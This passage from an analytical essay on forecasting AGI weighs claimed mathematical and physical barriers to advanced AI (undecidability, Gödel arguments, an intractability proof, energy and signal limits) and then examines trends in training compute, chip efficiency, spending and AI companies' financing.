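If specialists can answer both questions, the waiting time depends on cost and willingness to pay. If they can't name a method, the forecaster has no cost to put into the formula and has to guess the chance of a discovery. Suppose a missing method has a 5% chance of being discovered each year. The median wait is then between 13 and 14 years, with a 5% chance that it takes only one year and a 5% chance that it takes more than 58. Benson-Tilsen's guess about synthetic life is about as wide, ranging from next year, which is possible but unlikely, to 20 years, to 50 or more. Extra funding can raise the yearly chance, but nobody can say by how much until the method is known.

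A second check is whether reaching the end of the charted trend would mean reaching the goal. This was true for the cost of a genome, because a buyer who paid it got a genome. It is not true for a count of the cell functions that biologists have reproduced, because nobody knows how many functions a living cell needs or whether the reproduced ones will work together.

AGI is harder to classify because people can name a method and price it, but disagree about whether it would work. A forecaster can estimate separately whether the method would work and when it will become affordable. Suppose larger training runs will become affordable in eight years and have a 40% chance of being enough. If they are not enough, AGI needs a new idea, which has a 3% chance of arriving each year and costs little to use. The chance of AGI is then about 8% within five years and 56% within ten. Cheaper chips would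 bring the eight-year date forward, but they would not change the 40% chance that larger runs are enough, which Benson-Tilsen and Klainerman dispute.

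## Claims that physics or mathematics rules out advanced AI

Benson-Tilsen and Klainerman doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI, but neither claims that physics or mathematics rules it out. Some philosophers, physicists and cognitive scientists have made that stronger claim, based on theorems about what computers can't do or on physical limits to their speed and efficiency. Most of these theorems and limits are genuine, but each applies only under certain conditions, which the AI people would build often doesn't meet.

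### Problems that no computer can always solve

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that some precisely stated problems, which logicians call *undecidable*, have no general solution by computer. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always do this. A programmer could then write another program that applies H to its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about that program, so H can't exist.

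Undecidability rules out, in principle, only a method that works every time, and people have no such method either. Klainerman points out that Church and Turing's result leaves room for automated proof search. Within a fixed formal system, a computer can go through all possible proofs and will eventually find a proof of a given statement if one exists, but it may search forever if none does. This is usually too slow to be practical, but AI can speed up the search by suggesting promising approaches and useful intermediate steps.

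Other theorems concern how well people could predict or control a very capable AI. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists several of them alongside undecidability. They matter for safety, but they don't rule out advanced AI, because people can build a machine whose behavior they can't predict.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows the mind is not a machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books from 1989 on.

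The argument from Gödel's theorem starts with the assumption that a computer program, following a set of formal rules F, can prove everything a human mathematician can. Gödel's method produces a statement, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement." If F is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. The mathematician can see that G is true, but the program can't prove it, which contradicts the starting assumption.

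The argument is weak because the mathematician has shown only that G is true if F is consistent, which the program can prove too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must know that F is consistent. But F would be a complete description of the mathematician's own reasoning, probably far too long for anyone to read, and mathematicians do sometimes contradict themselves. Turing had already noted in 1947 that such theorems don't limit machines that are allowed to make mistakes. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, the program would fail to prove certain statements about its own rules, which few jobs require.

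Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows that thought may be a kind of computation, though not one an ordinary computer can perform. Penrose suggested that thought depends on undiscovered physics in the brain. If so, digital computers are the wrong route, but engineers who understood the physics could try to build a machine that uses it.

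### A proof that learning human behavior takes too long

A computer may be able to solve a problem in principle but take far too long to do it. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. For n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

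van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that creating human-like AI is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behavior and can use any learning method, present or future. Each data point pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that chooses human-like behavior slightly more often than chance would:

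Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviors and Bₛ the set of human-like ones in situation s, so |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance level. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If only one of two possible behaviors is human-like and the margin is 1/n², then for n = 1,000 the program has to be right only 50.0001% of the time. The learning method is also allowed to fail most of the time.

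The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives sample inputs with yes-or-no answers. It is told that either a short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and it must determine which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022, under standard assumptions, that this problem is intractable.

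Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could run it several times on the Perfect-vs-Chance samples, test the resulting programs on fresh samples and keep the best one. If that program beat a coin toss, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and if it didn't, a perfect predictor almost certainly wouldn't exist. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so the fast learning method can't exist.

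van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call today's systems "decoys" that look human until someone tests them rigorously. van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, put it more vividly: "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI." They accept that thought may be computation, so they don't say AGI is logically impossible, but a problem this hard would defeat any budget.

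### Human behavior is not arbitrary data

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in the argument. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that the Perfect-vs-Chance samples can come from any source that a fast program could imitate, so the proof works only if Dr. Ingenia's method can learn from every such source. But Dr. Ingenia needs to learn only human behavior, which is highly structured. Chess players, for example, nearly always follow the rules. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can produce, which computer scientists had known in broad terms since 1984.

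Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behavior" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet," a standard collection of images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that computers can't learn to label these photographs, though they have done this well since 2012. It would even show that they can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may work for trivially simple situations, where n is small. But n is large here, because a color image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 1.2 million bits.

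One way to repair the proof would be to show that human behavior includes unlearnable patterns. People can carry out calculations designed to be hard to reverse, such as those used in cryptography. Guerzhoy answers that they usually do so with pen and paper, and if the data include the written steps, learning may become much easier. If a person uses a secret key that is missing from the data, no learner can predict the result, but this matters little because an AI may still be able to do an accountant's work without being able to guess the accountant's password.

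Every practical learning method also favors some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design suited to natural images. Nobody knows whether an equally suitable design exists for AGI. Guerzhoy shows only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved human behavior unlearnable, and he doesn't claim to have shown that it is learnable.

Their result is about the worst case. A class of problems counts as hard if its hardest members are hard, even if most of the ones people care about are easy. Guerzhoy's example is satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each of many variables so that a list of conditions holds. No known method is fast on every list, but there is a fast method for lists in which each condition involves only two variables. Similarly, no method can settle every mathematical statement, yet in 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem,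 which generations of mathematicians had failed to solve.

Some problems are hard in typical cases too, and people who design secret codes look for them. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) argued that AI was already bringing most of the benefits people would expect if every solution that is easy to check were also easy to find, while codes remained secure. To rule out human-like AI, someone would have to show that human behavior is more like a code than like a photograph.

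### How far chips are from their energy limits

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum energy to erase a bit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the lost disorder must leave as heat. The limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that kept enough information to run every step backward could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built a competitive one.

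Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from the generation introduced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts and can perform about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which works out to 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erases ten bits, the chip uses about four million times Landauer's minimum energy.

Ordinary transistors will run into a different limit long before that. A transistor is a switch controlled by a voltage, and at room temperature it takes at least 60 millivolts to change the current tenfold. Making the "off" current 100,000 times smaller than the "on" current therefore takes at least 300 millivolts. Today's chips run at roughly 700 millivolts. The energy used each time a transistor switches rises with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage to 300 millivolts would cut that energy by a factor of about five.

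Chips can also save energy through smaller transistors, shorter wires and less leakage. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu combined such effects in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) and estimated a maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule for present transistor technology. The estimate is rough but leaves room for a large improvement.

| | Joules per 4-bit operation | B200's energy use as a multiple |
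|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 |
| Estimated floor for present transistors | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 500 |
| Landauer's minimum for ten bits | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | about 4 million |

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to improve by no more than about 100-fold in 15 years, partly because semiconductor physics was already limiting energy efficiency. Sanders had studied ways around the 60-millivolt limit for his doctorate. A 100-fold improvement in 15 years is about 36% a year, and at that pace chips would reach the estimated floor in about 20 years.

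### Signal delays in large training runs

Training a model takes many steps in sequence. At each step, the chips must process some data, exchange results and update the model before the next step can begin. Adding chips allows each step to process more data, but signals still need time to travel between the chips.

Light in glass fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip across a one-kilometer data center takes ten microseconds. If a training step needs 400 round trips one after another, it takes at least four milliseconds. A 90-day training run could then have almost two billion steps. In practice, steps in large runs take seconds, roughly a thousand times longer than this minimum.

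The practical limit is lower, because network equipment adds delays and chips need time to move data in and out of memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled these effects in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). They found that when a three-month training run exceeds about 10²⁸ FLOPs, chips begin to spend much of their time waiting for data, and that a three-month run of about 10³¹ FLOPs is infeasible. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. The first threshold is 20 times that amount, and the second is 20,000 times. Training runs have probably grown since, so developers may now be fairly close to the first threshold.

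This limit depends on how developers train their models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say much larger runs might be possible if developers could process more data per step or use models with fewer, wider layers. Training for longer would also raise the limit.

### Dettmers's case that hardware has stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for making AI models run on cheaper hardware, thinks the important limits are much nearer. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he begins with the movement of data. Smaller transistors have made arithmetic very efficient, but data still have to travel between memory and the parts of the chip that do the arithmetic. He writes that engineers could easily build a chip capable of 10¹⁹ operations a second, about a thousand times the B200's speed, but memory could not supply data fast enough.

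Energy figures support him. In the slides for *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), the computer architect John Hennessy gives an older estimate of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching data from a separate memory chip. A 16-bit multiplication on chips of the same generation took about one picojoule.

Dettmers next claims that GPUs, the chips that run most AI, reached their best performance for the price around 2018. He attributes later gains to features that engineers could add only once, such as faster memory, special circuits for multiplying matrices, and shorter numbers, which shrank from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. Two more halvings would reach one bit, so even if each doubled the speed, the remaining gain from shorter numbers would be fourfold. He expects improvements from combining chips more efficiently to run out in 2026 or 2027.

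Finally, he argues that steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources. Improvements in chips once offset this growth, and without them the cost of progress rises exponentially. In December 2025 he estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, published a rebuttal a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his argument that developers vastly underuse their chips and that designing software and hardware together could bring the next tenfold gain. On The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu added that today's models don't yet reflect the newest hardware. Better use alone could bring a tenfold gain only if chips now run at a tenth of their rated speed or less. It would also be another one-time gain, of the kind Dettmers expects to run out.

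Price data fit Dettmers's second claim poorly. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar in AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. He could attribute this growth to one-time features too, but engineers have now found several in a row, and the estimated transistor floor leaves room for more. His third claim leaves out most software progress, which helped cut the cost of reaching a given test score 13-fold a year in Roodman and Bye's data.

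AI also kept improving in the year after Dettmers wrote, though some of the results were expensive. Klainerman reports that OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem used as many as 10,000 AI agents. This expensive progress fits Dettmers's account of rising costs better than his forecast that scaling would soon end.

### What a 20-watt brain shows

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and weighs about 1.4 kilograms. Its fastest signals travel at around 100 meters a second, two million times slower than light in fiber. Any argument from heat, energy or signal speed that human-level intelligence is physically impossible must therefore be wrong, because the brain is a physical object that achieves it.

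Guerzhoy similarly argues that if producing human-level intelligence is intractable for any physical process, then either evolution was exponentially lucky or a widely believed conjecture about hard problems is false. He finds the second easier to accept. His argument works against a general claim of intractability, but less well against van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, because evolution didn't produce people by learning from samples of human behavior.

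The existence of the human brain doesn't prove that silicon chips can do the same work, that engineers will discover how, or that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. Dettmers argues that human brains have reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support two larger brains. But a limit on digestion doesn't apply to computers, and a one-gigawatt data center uses as much power as 50 million brains.

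The brain is also a poor guide to what AGI would cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that AGI is possible, but they estimate that brains were about 100,000 times more energy-efficient than computers in 2023. At that efficiency, a computer would need two megawatts to match one brain, which would cost $200 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

Chips at the estimated transistor floor would be about 500 times more efficient than the B200, which would not close a gap of that size. They would still bring the power down to about four kilowatts, which costs 40 cents an hour. If both estimates are right, ordinary chips running equally demanding software will never be as efficient as a brain, but electricity would not make them too expensive to use. The amount of computation a brain performs is very uncertain and could be thousands of times higher or lower than estimated.

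### Limits, routes and prices

The table sorts the claims by what they would rule out if they are correct.

| Claim | What it rules out | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | A method that settles every problem | True limit, for people too |
| Gödel argument | Digital computers that match mathematicians | One route, and unproven |
| Intractability proof | A fast method that learns from any data | True limit, not shown to cover human behavior |
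| Landauer's minimum | Erasing bits with less heat | True limit, very far from today's chips |
| Transistor floor | Ordinary chips over about 500 times as efficient as the B200 | One route |
| Signal delays | Three-month runs of about 10³¹ FLOPs | One route |
| Dettmers on hardware | Further scaling at a bearable cost | Cost |

Many arguments against language models also apply to only one route to advanced AI. One argument compares them to older programs that chose each word based on a fixed number of preceding words. Such a program can't add numbers of arbitrary length, but Guerzhoy says the comparison becomes less accurate as models get more training. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that language models lack an internal model of the world. Large enough networks could in principle contain one, so Guerzhoy reads this as a claim that they can't learn it from a feasible amount of text.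 Even if that is true, other data or another design might succeed.

Claims about cost are easy to mistake for claims of impossibility when they conclude that something will "never" happen. Dettmers says AGI must include physical work, and argues that robots won't do most of it because training data from the physical world are too expensive. He adds that many of the remaining tasks aren't worth automating. For example, he doubts he needs a robot to unload his dishwasher, which takes him two minutes. These are judgments about C and V, which can both change.

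*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes people who think AGI will never happen because of what it would take to run it on computer chips. It also considers a case in which each remotely controlled robot needs 10,000 high-end GPUs. At $2 an hour per GPU, each robot would cost $20,000 an hour to run. If an employer would pay $20 an hour, costs would have to fall 1,000-fold, which could take anywhere from about three years to more than twenty.

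## Computing power for training: predicted cost ceilings and what happened

Other researchers predicted before Dettmers that AI would soon cost too much to scale. In 2018 and 2020, they calculated what further growth in training would cost and described single runs costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Enough time has passed to check their results. In 2025, the computing for a leading model still cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

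### Carey's ten-year limit

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling every 3.5 months. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could keep paying for such growth.

Doubling every 3.5 months means growing almost elevenfold a year. The price of computing was falling by a factor of ten only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest training run had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years for the trend to continue. Carey estimated that the largest run so far, for DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million. He set the ceiling at $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, roughly the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The trend would reach that ceiling in five to six years. A technology company with $20 billion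 to spend would have to stop after 3.5 to 4.5 years. If new hardware made computing another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer, so Carey's outer limit was ten years.

Carey tried several prices for computing but held the growth rate of training runs and the size of the economy fixed. CSET's *AI and Compute*, a later report from a technology policy center at Georgetown University, assumed that the computing used in training runs doubles every 3.4 months and that its price stays fixed. Under those assumptions, and with Carey's starting cost and ceiling, training runs would reach the ceiling in about four years.

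The trend ended far below the ceiling. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 3,000 times as much computation as training AlphaGo Zero, while seven more years of the old trend would have meant 17 million times as much. Carey had called his figures upper bounds and said that growth might stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than people expected. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more optimistic and told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware.

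Some of the apparent slowdown may come from the choice of models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, uses a broader set and finds that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Growth between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4 was only about threefold a year, which suggests that AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of compute for its time. If so, OpenAI's trend was too steep because it ended on an outlier.

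An error in the growth rate also shifts every date predicted from it. Carey's median estimate for simulating a human brain through 18 years of childhood was about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, and he expected the trend to pass that figure within 3.5 years. The compute used to train Grok 4 came close to it after seven years.

### The price of a lower error rate

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) asked in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* how much computation a given improvement takes. They collected 1,058 papers on tasks such as image labeling and translation, and compared the models' error rates with the computing power they used.

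On ImageNet, computation rose with roughly the ninth power of performance, measured as one divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore took about 2⁹, or 512, times as much computation. In theory, it could take as little as 16 times as much. Error falls at best with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes four times as much data. These networks have more parameters than there are data points, so the network must also grow fourfold, and training computation scales with the size of the network multiplied by the amount of data.

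The team then projected the cost of reaching lower error rates on 2020 hardware. They tried two curves, one in which computation rises as a fixed power of performance and one in which it rises exponentially with performance.

| Task | Error rate in 2020 | Target | Cost, power curve | Cost, exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling images (ImageNet) | 11.5% | 5% | $100 billion | $10¹⁹ |
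| Finding objects in images | 46.7% | 30% | $10¹⁵ | $10²¹ |
| Answering questions | 4.6% | 2% | $10 million | $10¹⁵ |
| Translating English to French | 54.4% | 30% | $10¹⁵ | $10²² |

The world produces a little over $10¹⁴ worth of goods and services a year, so no budget could have covered several of these targets. But the projections depend heavily on the choice of curve. The two curves fit the existing data about equally well, yet their ImageNet projections differ by a factor of 100 million. The lower ImageNet figure also depends on how the team measured computation. It assumes a 100,000-fold increase over a run that cost about $1 million, which matches the exponent of about 14 they found by measuring the hardware used. The ninth power comes from a different measure and would give an 1,800-fold increase, or a cost of about $2 billion.

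Thompson and colleagues deliberately held hardware and methods fixed. They did not expect anyone to reach the targets this way, and offered the figures as a measure of how much efficiency would have to improve.

Hardware and methods have both improved since the paper estimated that reaching the ImageNet target would cost $100 billion. The paper estimates that the target needs about 10²⁸ FLOPs, 20 times what was used to train Grok 4. If Grok 4's computing cost between $250 million and $750 million, in line with other leading models of 2025, the ImageNet run would now cost $5 billion to $15 billion.

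The 2020 study also found that three years of better algorithms had the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing power, or about 2.2-fold a year, though the team was unsure whether this applied to the best models. Thompson later co-wrote *The Price of Progress*, which puts the gain from algorithms at around threefold a year, excluding the fall in hardware prices. If that rate and the recent rate for chips both applied to ImageNet, the 100,000-fold gap would close in under eight years without anyone spending more than the original $1 million. The rates come from language models, so this estimate is only an illustration. Still, the projected cost of $100 billion, which assumed fixed methods, was a poor guide to what anyone would eventually have to pay.

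### Spending, chips and algorithms

Developers can train a better model by spending more, by using chips with better *price-performance* (more computation per dollar of hardware), or by using methods with higher *algorithmic efficiency*, which need less computation to reach a given level of performance. Researchers multiply the three factors to get *effective compute*, the amount of computation that would have been needed to get the same result with the old methods.

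Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold a year. Its 49% figure for the yearly gain in price-performance has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of about 37% lies near the bottom of that range. Carey's assumptions work out to between 21% and 78% a year, so he got this part right. For algorithmic efficiency, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that all come to about three- or fourfold a year. With the lowest of these, effective compute grows by

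3.5 × 1.49 × 3 ≈ 16 times a year

Growth in spending and price-performance alone would multiply training computation by 5.2 each year, close to the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for language models since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth. Thompson and colleagues had already noticed that developers were using more machines. Training a leading image model took two chips and less than a week in 2012, and about a thousand chips and six days in 2019.

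Once algorithms are included, the largest contributor depends on how fast they improve, which nobody knows well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The table shows the effect of different rates.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Share from spending | Share from algorithms | Share from chips |
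|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 53% | 30% | 17% |
| 3-fold | 16-fold | 46% | 40% | 15% |
| 10-fold | 52-fold | 32% | 58% | 10% |
| 50-fold | 260-fold | 23% | 70% | 7% |

Algorithms have contributed more than spending if their yearly gain is above 3.5-fold, and less if it is below. Chips have contributed least in every row.

The estimates vary so much partly because developers rarely publish how much computation they used, and tests become too easy within a few years, which leaves few models to compare. Researchers also measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. The ​median gives a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. Matching an existing model is easier than surpassing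 it, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers. In one early case, a copy kept 97% of the original's abilities for 3% of the computation. Copying helps a latecomer catch up, but the leading developer has no better model to copy.

"Algorithmic" may also be the wrong word, since Epoch AI attributes much of the gain to better training data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, theirs would differ by a factor of about a million, and their designs look too similar to explain a gap that large.

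### Efficiency that depends on scale

Some algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ FLOPs of training and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computation. If that pattern continued to 10²³ FLOPs, the advantage would be more than 20,000 times, although the largest runs in the experiment were 100,000 times smaller. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data accounted for most of the gain.

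If this is right, efficiency improved partly because developers spent more. A developer that had stayed with small models would have gained little from the transformer, however skilled its researchers were.

Finding new methods also takes computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that took significant resources, the computation needed to develop one doubled every year. Efficiency might therefore improve more slowly if computing budgets stopped growing.

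But efficiency can improve without larger training runs. According to Epoch AI, models became more capable over roughly the past year without much growth in training computation, and better data probably explain this more easily than efficiency gains that depend on scale.

### Chips, electricity and construction time

*AI in 2030* projects that the largest training runs in 2030 will use about 10²⁹ FLOPs, about 1,000 times as much computation as the largest runs in 2025. At that size, delays between chips would slow a three-month run, and developers would also need enough chips, electricity and buildings.

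Training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips only while they use a small share of it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that installed capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year and that a leading run used about 2.5% of it. If runs grow four- to fivefold a year, a single run would need every AI chip in the world after five to seven years.

The same arithmetic applies to whole companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the total triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, they can hardly grow faster than chip production. Demand is already raising prices. The hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in 2026, even though newer chips gave buyers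 more performance per dollar. Scarce memory could also raise prices, since according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* it now makes up 63% of an AI chip's component cost, up from 52% in early 2024.

Electricity is more a problem of supply than of price. *AI in 2030* projects that the largest runs could need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the largest power plants generate. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, including construction costs spread over its life. Even if electricity made up all $0.9 billion of the operating expenses, doubling its price would raise the total by only 11%, so developers can afford to outbid most other users, but the power still has to be generated. Thirty gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch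 AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, which expects the United States and China to have an easier time. Developers can also split a run between several sites, or build their own gas plants or solar panels with batteries.

Building a gigawatt data center takes about two years. If training budgets grow 3.5-fold a year, a developer has to order buildings for a budget 12 times its present one before it knows whether customers will pay for it. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), a company that orders too much capacity loses money, and one that orders too little loses customers. In April 2026 Anthropic had too little capacity, and its paying users ran into usage limits and outages.

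### Borrowing for the next data center

A typical gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front, so ten gigawatts would cost $380 billion. That is slightly more than Carey's ceiling for a single experiment, which is 1% of American GDP. But this comparison makes Carey's forecast look more accurate than it is, because a data center lasts for years and serves many runs. *AI in 2030* projects that the computing for one leading model in 2030 will cost billions of dollars, even if the data center used for it costs hundreds of billions.

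Anthropic has shown that a developer can borrow far more than its income would normally support. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at under $9 billion a year, it announced a $50 billion plan for American data centers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since provided. About $34.5 billion of it pays for Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. Broadcom, which profits when Google deploys more of these chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion lacks this protection and is last in line for repayment, so investors charge 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers, with Google backing part of the rent.

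Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Executives of three cloud companies discussed a less optimistic outlook on a panel held by The Information. In its introduction to the panel, The Information called capital, rather than computing power, the main bottleneck. It combined a forecast of 156 gigawatts of data center demand by 2030 with a price of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, for a total approaching $7 trillion. Anthropic's deals show that lenders will provide tens of billions of dollars, but they are weak evidence that lenders would provide trillions, particularly since Broadcom and Google can guarantee only a limited amount of debt.

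Anthropic's accounts support both sides. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article on a stock market filing of November 2, reports that the company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The company can meet them only if it grows several times larger or has many years to pay.

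The same filing shows an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, after a profit of $974 million the previous quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. But the loss also includes $2 billion for a program that matches employees' donations. Without that charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Neither loss shows that training has become unaffordable. The fall in the adjusted profit margin, from 19% to 15%, is better evidence of pressure from computing costs.

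### Why spending has to slow and efficiency does not

AI spending can't exceed the economy's total output. Epoch AI expects worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. To quadruple computing capacity every year while chips improve by 49% a year, investors would have to spend 2.7 times as much each year. At that rate, AI spending would equal all of world output in about five years, assuming the world economy grew 5% a year. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year. If total AI spending grew at that slower pace, it would reach a tenth of world output in under five years and all of it in under ten.

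Growth in spending therefore has to fall to the economy's growth rate eventually, and probably well before AI takes up a tenth of the economy. Carey made the same argument in 2018, with a ceiling of 1% of American GDP for one experiment. The exact ceiling matters less than it seems, because spending that grows 2.7-fold a year would reach a ceiling ten times higher less than two and a half years later.

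Efficiency has no such limit, because it is not a share of a larger total. A developer with a constant budget can buy better chips every year and run better algorithms on them. Chips will eventually reach physical limits, but today's are far from them, and nobody has found a comparable limit for algorithms. The table shows how long a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute would take if chips keep improving by 49% a year.

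| Growth in spending | Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Wait for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 2.5 years |
| 5% a year | 3-fold a year | 4.5 years |
| 5% a year | 2-fold a year | 6.1 years |
| 5% a year | None | 15 years |

A slowdown in spending would therefore nearly double the wait if algorithms kept improving as before. The wait would be longer still if smaller experiments and the lack of larger runs also slowed progress in algorithms, so the evidence on scale matters a great deal for long-range forecasts.

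### Whether revenue can keep pace

Some forecasters expect a plateau around the end of the decade. In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI writes that the growth of computing power "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon." It does not predict that progress will stop abruptly, since constant investment would still add to the stock of chips for years. But the cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on the build-out, and by June five of the largest were on course to invest more than their operations brought in, which would force them to borrow or draw on savings.

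On a more optimistic view, AI will earn enough to pay for its own growth. *AI in 2030* points out that leading developers' revenue had been roughly tripling every year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if that continued. AI that raised productivity across the economy would be worth trillions. In one simplified economic model that the report cites, which assumes that a large enough training run can automate all work, the best level of investment quickly rises to more than a tenth of world output.

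The latest figures support this view for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier and 47% higher than in the previous quarter. If that quarterly growth continues, revenue will grow 4.7-fold a year, while the company's computing bill has been growing fourfold a year. OpenAI's sales grew 18% in a quarter, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026). That is less than twofold a year, while its computing bill has been tripling each year. In August, OpenAI's annualized revenue was below about $43 billion, judging by Semafor's comparison with Anthropic, and it had committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

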